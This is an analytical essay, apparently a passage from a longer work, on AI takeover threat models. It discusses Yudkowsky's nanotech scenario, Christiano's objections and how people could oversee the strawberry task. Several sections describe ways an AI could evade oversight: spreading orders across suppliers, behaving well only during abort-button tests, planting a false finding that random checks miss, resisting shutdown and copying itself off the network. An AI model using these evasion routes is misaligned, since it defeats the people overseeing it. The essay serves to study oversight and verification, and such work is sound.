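In *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (September 2026), Anthropic describes how its researchers asked its AI model, Claude, to search public DNA databases for unusual enzymes of a type that copies RNA into DNA. About 950 copies of Claude looked through more than 200,000 genes in 21 hours and picked out 20 candidates. Anthropic estimates that this would take an expert weeks or even months, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*. If an expert would need eight weeks,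 the search was 64 times as fast.

One copy of Claude noticed that some viruses that infect bacteria have a row of repeated DNA sequences beside two genes. The arrangement resembles CRISPR, so it might lead to a new way of editing genes. Goel (2026) explains in *Claude AI discovers CRISPR-like gene-editing system* that biologists already knew the enzyme but had apparently missed the significance of what surrounds it. Human scientists did all the laboratory work and found that the repeats produce a series of short RNAs. When Anthropic published, nobody knew what the system does, and other scientists had not yet reviewed the work.

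A few days later, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen questioned whether Claude had made the discovery by itself. He said that his team had been sharing its research with Claude and that the new finding matched this research, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). The Turkish newspaper report *Claude'un keşfettiği açıklanan enzim sistemin arkasındaki gerçek!* names him as Mestre and says his group had studied the system for four years without publishing its findings. He worried that Anthropic might have used the group's information to train later versions of Claude. Anthropic replied that it knew of no published work describing the system, that its biologists could not see what users typed, and that it had not trained Claude on that text.

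The 21-hour search is much weaker evidence that AI can replace years of human work if Claude learned about the system from the Copenhagen group. Even if it didn't, the search relied on DNA sequences that other people had spent years collecting. Either way, the AI mainly sped up the analysis of existing data. Understanding such a system may also take far longer than finding it, which could be why the group had worked for four years without publishing, though there could be other reasons.

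### The AI that orders its own parts

Yudkowsky's best-known scenario requires an AI to replace far more experiments than these projects did. In item 2 of MIRI's version of his list, he claims that a sufficiently powerful AI with a moderately good way to affect the world could soon do without human infrastructure. His example is nanotechnology, here meaning machines that build things out of individual molecules. The AI orders materials from ordinary companies and gets someone unaware that an AI is involved to put them together. The result is a tiny factory that can build better machines, which multiply, spread around the world and kill everyone at the same time.

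A listener to the Bankless podcast objected that such an AI would still depend on human hands. In the follow-up interview, *Transcript: Yudkowsky on Bankless follow-up Q&A*, Yudkowsky agreed that it would probably start by getting people to do things, because that is easy. But he expected it to want its own machines as soon as possible, because people would seem "glacially slow" to it. He imagined a mind that thinks 10,000 times as fast as a human, to which a two-day delivery would feel like a 55-year wait. When a host said that the necessary technology did not exist, Yudkowsky answered that the AI would invent it and would not need to tell the world what it was doing.

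This explains well why an AI would want faster hands, but not how it could get them quickly. The AI could use its 55 subjective years to improve its design, but it would still have to wait two days to learn whether the parts worked. If they didn't, it would have to order more, so the scenario is fast only if the AI gets nearly everything right by thinking.

Yudkowsky writes in item 11 that nobody could afford to train an AI through a million failed attempts at nanotechnology. He adds that an AI would not get 1,000 failed tries at burning all the world's GPUs, because people would notice. On his account, repeated failure exposes an AI, so to succeed in secret it would need a plan that works after very few attempts.

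Scientists have argued about this kind of nanotechnology for decades. Yudkowsky relies on the engineer Eric Drexler's analysis of it in his 1992 book *Nanosystems*. In 2001, the Nobel Prize-winning chemist Richard Smalley objected that no machine could place atoms one by one, because the "fingers" holding them would be too fat and too sticky. Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers, and that living cells already use molecular machines to build complicated molecules.

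Cells show that some molecular machines can copy themselves, so the general idea is not absurd. But cells evolved through an enormous number of trials over billions of years, so they provide little evidence about how few trials a designer would need. Yudkowsky can also answer that nanotechnology is only his example, and that a superintelligence might find a better method. Smalley's objection would then not refute his general claim, but this answer doesn't show whether the other method would need fewer experiments.

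Christiano accepts that AI could eventually overpower people but disagrees with Yudkowsky about the order of events. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, he says Yudkowsky describes what would happen if somebody magically received an extraordinarily powerful AI. He thinks that long before any AI can use nanotechnology to overpower people, weaker ones will either have killed people by more ordinary means or have greatly advanced human research. He also doubts that AIs could hide their abilities until then, because developers constantly train them to do impressive things, which would weed out any that held back. People should therefore see slightly less impressive feats before nanotechnology.

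The laboratory projects of 2026 fit this prediction, since they were modest steps that the companies announced publicly. People can learn from these projects what AIs can do, but not what a particular AI is planning. A supplier who knows that AIs can design experiments still can't tell which of today's orders is dangerous. Companies also decide which results to publish and when, so outsiders may be slow to hear about new abilities.

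Christiano also thinks there is a good chance that an AI catastrophe would look like an abrupt coup, with little opportunity to resist. He expects AI to go from having strong effects on the world to making it unrecognisable within years, and possibly within months. If he is right, people will see AI's abilities grow but may have little time to respond.

### What suppliers and neighbours would notice

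A plan that needs fewer experiments is also easier to hide, because it requires fewer orders for materials. If each order independently has a 1 per cent chance of prompting an investigation, ten orders have about a 10 per cent chance of prompting at least one, and 300 orders have about a 95 per cent chance. A careful AI could reduce the risk by placing ordinary-looking orders with many companies, so that each saw only a fragment of the plan.

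The American atomic bomb project shows how little people may learn from seeing part of a project. By 1945, tens of thousands of people worked at Oak Ridge in Tennessee, where the government was enriching uranium. They saw the huge factories, but most learned what the work was for only after the bombing of Hiroshima. Yet in 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American physicists had stopped publishing papers on nuclear fission, and correctly suspected that they were working on a bomb.

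Flyorov could draw this conclusion from a few missing papers only because he already knew that fission might make a bomb possible. Physical work leaves traces, but people may lack the knowledge to interpret them, as with the outputs in item 29. The enzyme system that Anthropic announced is a harmless example, because Anthropic's biologists can watch every step of their experiments and still not know what the system does.

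Automated laboratories would at least keep detailed records that overseers could examine. In the OpenAI project, software also checked every experiment before the robots ran it, but the purpose was to make sure that the robots could physically carry it out. Judging an experiment's ultimate purpose would be much harder, especially if the AI divided its work between several laboratories. Suppliers and laboratories could see more of a plan by sharing their records, though somebody would still have to recognise which combinations of orders were dangerous.

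Some harmful actions don't require a laboratory. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 used only computers and took three days. A cyberattack leaves digital records, but the attacker doesn't have to wait for cells to grow or supplies to arrive.

Amodei gave more weight to such routes in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026). He calls an AI's lack of a body the best possible argument against the idea that it could take over the world, but he is not convinced, because an AI could take control of existing machines, such as self-driving cars, or design and build robots. He also doubts that it would need a physical presence to control people, because people often act on behalf of someone they have never met. This is compatible with his earlier view that biology takes time, because an AI can give someone an order without first running years of experiments.

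An AI would need less physical work to control people than to replace them. It runs on computers that need electricity, repairs and spare parts, so if it killed everyone before it had machines to provide these, it would soon stop running. To survive, it would have to keep people alive and working, or first build a great deal of physical equipment. This is a stronger reason to expect physical bottlenecks than the slowness of any single experiment, because hacking alone can't produce a working power station.

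But the AI might not need to hide the construction. If its robots made cheap goods or repaired power lines well, companies and governments would have good reasons to order more robots. People could watch the new factories go up for years and welcome them, and by the time they wanted to stop the construction, the AI might no longer need their help.

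## The strawberry task

People who welcome an AI's factories because the goods are cheap are judging the AI by its products. In a hypothetical task from Yudkowsky, an AI must place on a plate two strawberries that are identical cell by cell, and then do nothing else. The strawberries are nearly worthless, which makes it easier to see how much people can learn from a good product about how the AI made it.

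### Where the task comes from

Yudkowsky described a forerunner of the strawberry task in his March 2016 article *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI*. He asked how to build an AGI that could "paint all cars pink" without then filling the reachable universe with pink cars. The article is about AIs that carry out limited jobs chosen by their users and have no long-term plans of their own.

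By February 2018 Yudkowsky had switched to an example about strawberries. In an interview that month, he told the American writer and podcaster Sam Harris that nearly all the difficulty of alignment is already present in the instruction to make two strawberries "identical down to the cellular (but not molecular) level". The transcript is MIRI's *Sam Harris and Eliezer Yudkowsky on “AI: Racing Toward the Brink”* (2018). He introduced the example as the way he sometimes put it, so he had probably used it before.

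He chose the task because nobody can copy a strawberry today, so the AI would have to invent new biotechnology, although physics does not rule out making a copy. The task also raises no deep moral question. He guessed that getting the strawberries onto the plate without destroying the universe was 90 per cent of the work, "if not 99%".

The task could affect the rest of the universe because an AI whose only goal is to succeed never has a reason to stop. Suppose it puts the probability that the strawberries match and are on the plate at 99 per cent. It could measure them again and reach 99.9 per cent, then guard the plate and reach 99.99. Each precaution adds less certainty than the one before, but if the AI has no other goal, even a tiny gain justifies any harm to other people. Yudkowsky mentions giant fortresses around the strawberries, extra superintelligences to help with the work, and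 steps to prevent anyone from shutting the AI down.

### What each part tests

Soares, in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), explains what the parts of the order are for. Copying at the level of cells requires a very capable AI. If the AI makes strawberries rather than something else, its developers have shown that they can direct it. If it then does nothing else, it is probably corrigible, meaning that it lets people correct it or switch it off. (Soares allows that it might instead have an excellent grasp of what people mean by inaction.)

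Soares expects AIs to gain the ability without the direction and the restraint. He imagines a company called OpenMind that trains its AIs in video games. The AIs follow instructions in English, leave a game when an operator's character tells them to, and learn not to strip-mine the landscape in Minecraft. The company concludes that alignment is easy. Then one AI becomes able to master fields far outside its training, such as physics and bioengineering, and loses its good habits in the process. Soares compares this with evolution, which selected our ancestors for passing on their genes but produced people who invented condoms.

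One commenter under the post thought the comparison supported the opposite conclusion, because humans have been very successful at passing on their genes. Another asked whether developers could keep correcting an AI if its abilities grew gradually. These are objections to Soares's forecast of how most AIs would do on the strawberry task, which could still be a good test even if his forecast is wrong.

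### Objections to the test

One participant in the discussion of Soares's post suspected that even an aligned AI would fail the task, because an AI that cared about people would not stand by while about 1.8 people died every second. If making the strawberries took ten years, about 570 million people would die in the meantime. A good AI might therefore fail a test that an indifferent one could pass, and the task may be harder than achieving the kind of alignment people need.

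Defenders of the task reply that it is much easier to give an AI one limited job than to give it everything people value. In a footnote, Soares recommends giving the first AGIs simple, limited goals that end the immediate danger, and leaving the rest of the future to some more reliable process. This explains why people might want an AI that ignores the dying, but it doesn't show that they could build one.

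The same critic doubted that they could. Training seems likely to produce open-ended goals, so an AI that had learned to create one puppy would probably try to create another. The critic thought an AI that makes lots of dogs would be much easier to build than one that makes two strawberries and stops, because humans show that a mind can come to care about dogs. Asked why the strawberry problem might have no solution, the critic said only that any solution might be much harder than aligning an AI for a pivotal act.

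This is a serious objection to the last part of the order. People who stop after finishing a job usually do so because they are tired or want to do something else, and there is no known example of a mind that does one very difficult thing and then wants nothing.

Another commenter complained that "nothing else" has no clear boundary, since the atoms in the strawberries have to come from somewhere, the computers use energy, and the AI would have to develop new technology. A defender replied that Yudkowsky mainly means that the AI should not steer the large-scale state of the world. People could put supplies in a room, or in a football stadium if necessary, and ask the AI to work with those. This reading allows the AI to use up the supplies and rules out building a fortress across the county, but it leaves open what counts as steering when a small action has large effects.

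The commenter also said that the task does not resemble anything people want, and preferred a test associated with Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, in which a robot enters an unfamiliar home and makes coffee. The defender answered that the strawberry task is similar in kind and difficulty to the most promising pivotal acts. Making coffee requires far less intelligence, and people understand it so well that they could steer the robot by remote control. This is a good answer if people need AI to perform pivotal acts, but Christiano denies that they do.

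The commenter's last complaint, that "identical on the cellular level" is not a scientific concept, seems the easiest to fix. People could require both strawberries to have the same number of cells, with each cell the same type as its counterpart and within half a cell's width of the same position. The tolerance is arbitrary, but an engineer could work with it.

### A thousand people for a hundred years

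Yudkowsky's argument for opacity works only if the plan depends on something people do not know. In *faul_sname's Shortform* (2023), a running page of short posts on LessWrong, faul_sname argues that the missing knowledge would consist of solutions to a very large number of moderately hard laboratory problems. faul_sname contrasts this with the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved problem about prime numbers, which probably requires a great insight.

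The plan begins by preserving the plate for decades or possibly centuries. Researchers obtain fertilised ovules (the parts of a flower that become seeds) with identical genes and almost identical shapes. They learn to grow these into fruit without a parent plant, as others have partly done with tomatoes. They strip the strawberry's genome down to the minimum and alter it so that cells divide only when they receive a signal such as light. Then they debug the process until it gives the same result every time, and grow two strawberries. faul_sname guesses that this might take a thousand people a hundred years, and that much of what they learned would apply only to the strawberry, or even only to the chosen genome.

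The plan already has a problem of the kind predicted in it. A tomato is a swollen ovary, so growing one from an ovary makes sense, but the flesh of a strawberry is the swollen tip of the flower stalk, and the true fruits are the 200 or so pips on its surface. Methods for tomatoes may therefore help even less than faul_sname expected.

One critic objected that chaos would ruin any plan fixed entirely in advance, so the fruit would need controllers inside it. faul_sname agreed that small differences would grow, and suggested correcting each cell's size, shape and orientation using light and light-released growth hormones. The critic also thought it was wild to claim that anyone basically knew how to do this, and that the simplest method might involve nanotechnology. faul_sname accepted that the details would probably fail and that Yudkowsky had probably expected something more like science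 fiction, but maintained that patient work would be enough.

In the interview with Harris, Yudkowsky contrasted the air conditioner with wet towels, a simpler way to cool a room that people in the Middle Ages could have understood because sweat cools them in the same way. On faul_sname's account, the strawberry project would consist of thousands of parts, each as simple to understand as wet towels, and the difficulty would come from how many there were.

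### The design

This four-stage analysis of the task does not come from Yudkowsky, Soares or their critics, and its figures are illustrative. Suppose the AI first hands over a complete design, including a genome, plans for the equipment and the software to run it.

People could already check much of this. They could add up the materials and power the design needs, compare its DNA with that of known viruses and toxin genes, and reject any machine that copies itself or connects to the internet. They would need AI help, new experiments or both to learn what an unfamiliar gene does, or how thousands of changes to a genome affect one another.

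Suppose the design relies on 10,000 new findings, each of which takes one person a week to test. Testing them all would take one person about 200 years, a five-hundredth of the labour in faul_sname's estimate. If the overseers tested only 500 at random, and 1 per cent of the findings were wrong, they would almost certainly find an error. But if the AI had planted a single false finding, they would have only a 5 per cent chance of testing it. Random checks are therefore much better at exposing careless work than a single planted error. Even testing every finding separately would not show what happens when people combine them.

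The AI's first design would probably fail, because papers about strawberries contain mistakes and nobody has ever measured most of what the AI needs to know. It also could not grow pairs of strawberries until two matched by chance. A strawberry of 20 cubic centimetres with cells a tenth of a millimetre wide has about 20 million cells. Even if each cell had only a one-in-a-million chance of differing from its counterpart, a pair would match perfectly only about once in 500 million attempts.

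The AI therefore has to correct differences as they arise. It does not need to predict what either strawberry will look like, because the task only requires the two to match each other. But a design that works this way would be mostly rules for responding to measurements, so people could not tell from it what the equipment would do on a given day.

### The building

The overseers can observe more once the AI starts building. They can control what enters the laboratory, keep samples from each step and stop the work whenever they do not understand it. According to Arbital, a task AI should ask its users before it develops any new technology. Its abort button should also stop whatever the AI has built, because switching off only the AI could leave its nanomachines running. People could test the button early, while the machines were still harmless, but an AI that recognised the test might behave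 well only during the test.

The overseers could not review each correction to the fruit. If every cell needed one adjustment an hour, the equipment would make more than 5,000 adjustments a second, so people would have to approve its rules in advance. The overseers and the AI would both need a new instrument, because present microscopes cannot see individual cells deep inside a living strawberry. If the AI designed the only one, the overseers would rely on its honesty about what the instrument showed.

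The AI's errors would grow quickly at this stage. Suppose, as a simplification, that a strawberry grew from one cell by regular doubling. If one of the 1,024 cells present after ten doublings missed its next division, the finished strawberry would be about 8,000 cells short. If a faulty sensor failed to detect the missed division for a few days, the error would be much harder to repair.

A strawberry usually ripens about a month after the flower opens, so a hundred experiments that each depended on the one before would take more than eight years.

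### The finished strawberries

The finished strawberries are much easier to check. A laboratory could set each one in wax, cut it into about 3,000 slices a hundredth of a millimetre thick, photograph the slices, and use ordinary software to match the cells. The tolerance would have to allow for distortion from the cutting. People could do all this without knowing how the AI grew the fruit, so it is a good example of Christiano's claim that checking is easier than inventing.

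The check destroys the strawberries. People could keep one pair by asking for two and cutting up one chosen by coin toss, but this would give only indirect evidence about the pair they kept. A scanner that could see every cell in a living fruit would solve the problem, if people could build one without relying on the AI.

An honest AI could fail the inspection because its scanner missed differences that independent slices would reveal. Timing also matters, because the strawberries might stop matching within hours as their living cells change and mould grows unevenly. An AI that cared about the match itself would have a reason to freeze or guard them, but the order is to put them on the plate and stop.

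The inspection would also miss anything below the level of cells. Yudkowsky deliberately lets the molecules differ, so two strawberries could pass and still contain a slow poison. Researchers could test for known poisons and feed samples to animals, but neither test would rule out an unfamiliar substance that took years to act.

### The side effects

People could search the laboratory for leftover machines, compare the supplies it started with to what remained, and read its network records, possibly with an AI's help. But finding an unknown molecule that copied itself would probably require new instruments and some idea of what to look for.

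Humans could never confirm that making the strawberries had no other effects. The laboratory's fans could stir the air enough to change which storms occur a few weeks later, and not even the AI could predict how. Nobody can compare the world with an otherwise identical one in which the AI did not make the strawberries. The restriction against doing anything else makes sense only if it is limited to effects that are large, harmful or intended, which is close to the defender's reading.

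Steering a chaotic system takes repeated corrections, so inspectors should look hardest for anything still active after the strawberries are finished, such as a hidden program or a person following the AI's instructions. But they could still miss harm that needs no further steering, such as a gas that damages the ozone layer wherever the wind carries it.

Physical bottlenecks make some side effects much easier to notice than others. Building a fortress takes concrete, lorries and months of work, but copying a program to an outside computer may take only a few minutes, and if the network records are incomplete, nobody may ever find out. A sealed room with no internet connection would be better protection than any inspection of the fruit.

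### What a perfect plate would prove

One AI might make the strawberries and stop, while another makes equally good ones after copying itself to a computer in another country. People who start out thinking the two equally likely should still think so after examining the fruit, because both AIs would pass. If they then searched for side effects with a method that catches 60 per cent of dangerous AIs and never flags a safe one, a clean result would raise the chance that the AI is safe from 50 per cent to about 71 per cent.

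The example therefore shows that people can fully verify a result without learning anything about whether the means were safe. This supports Yudkowsky's view of outputs such as the design, which affect the world in many ways besides the one people asked for. The example does not show that people could never check the means, since much of the evidence would be in the laboratory and its records.

The thought experiment also cannot show how real AIs will behave. Yudkowsky imagined the fortress-building AI as caring about one thing, and Soares invented OpenMind's disappointment. We need evidence from actual systems to tell whether training produces such minds. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 are better evidence on restraint, although they were far from able to copy a strawberry.
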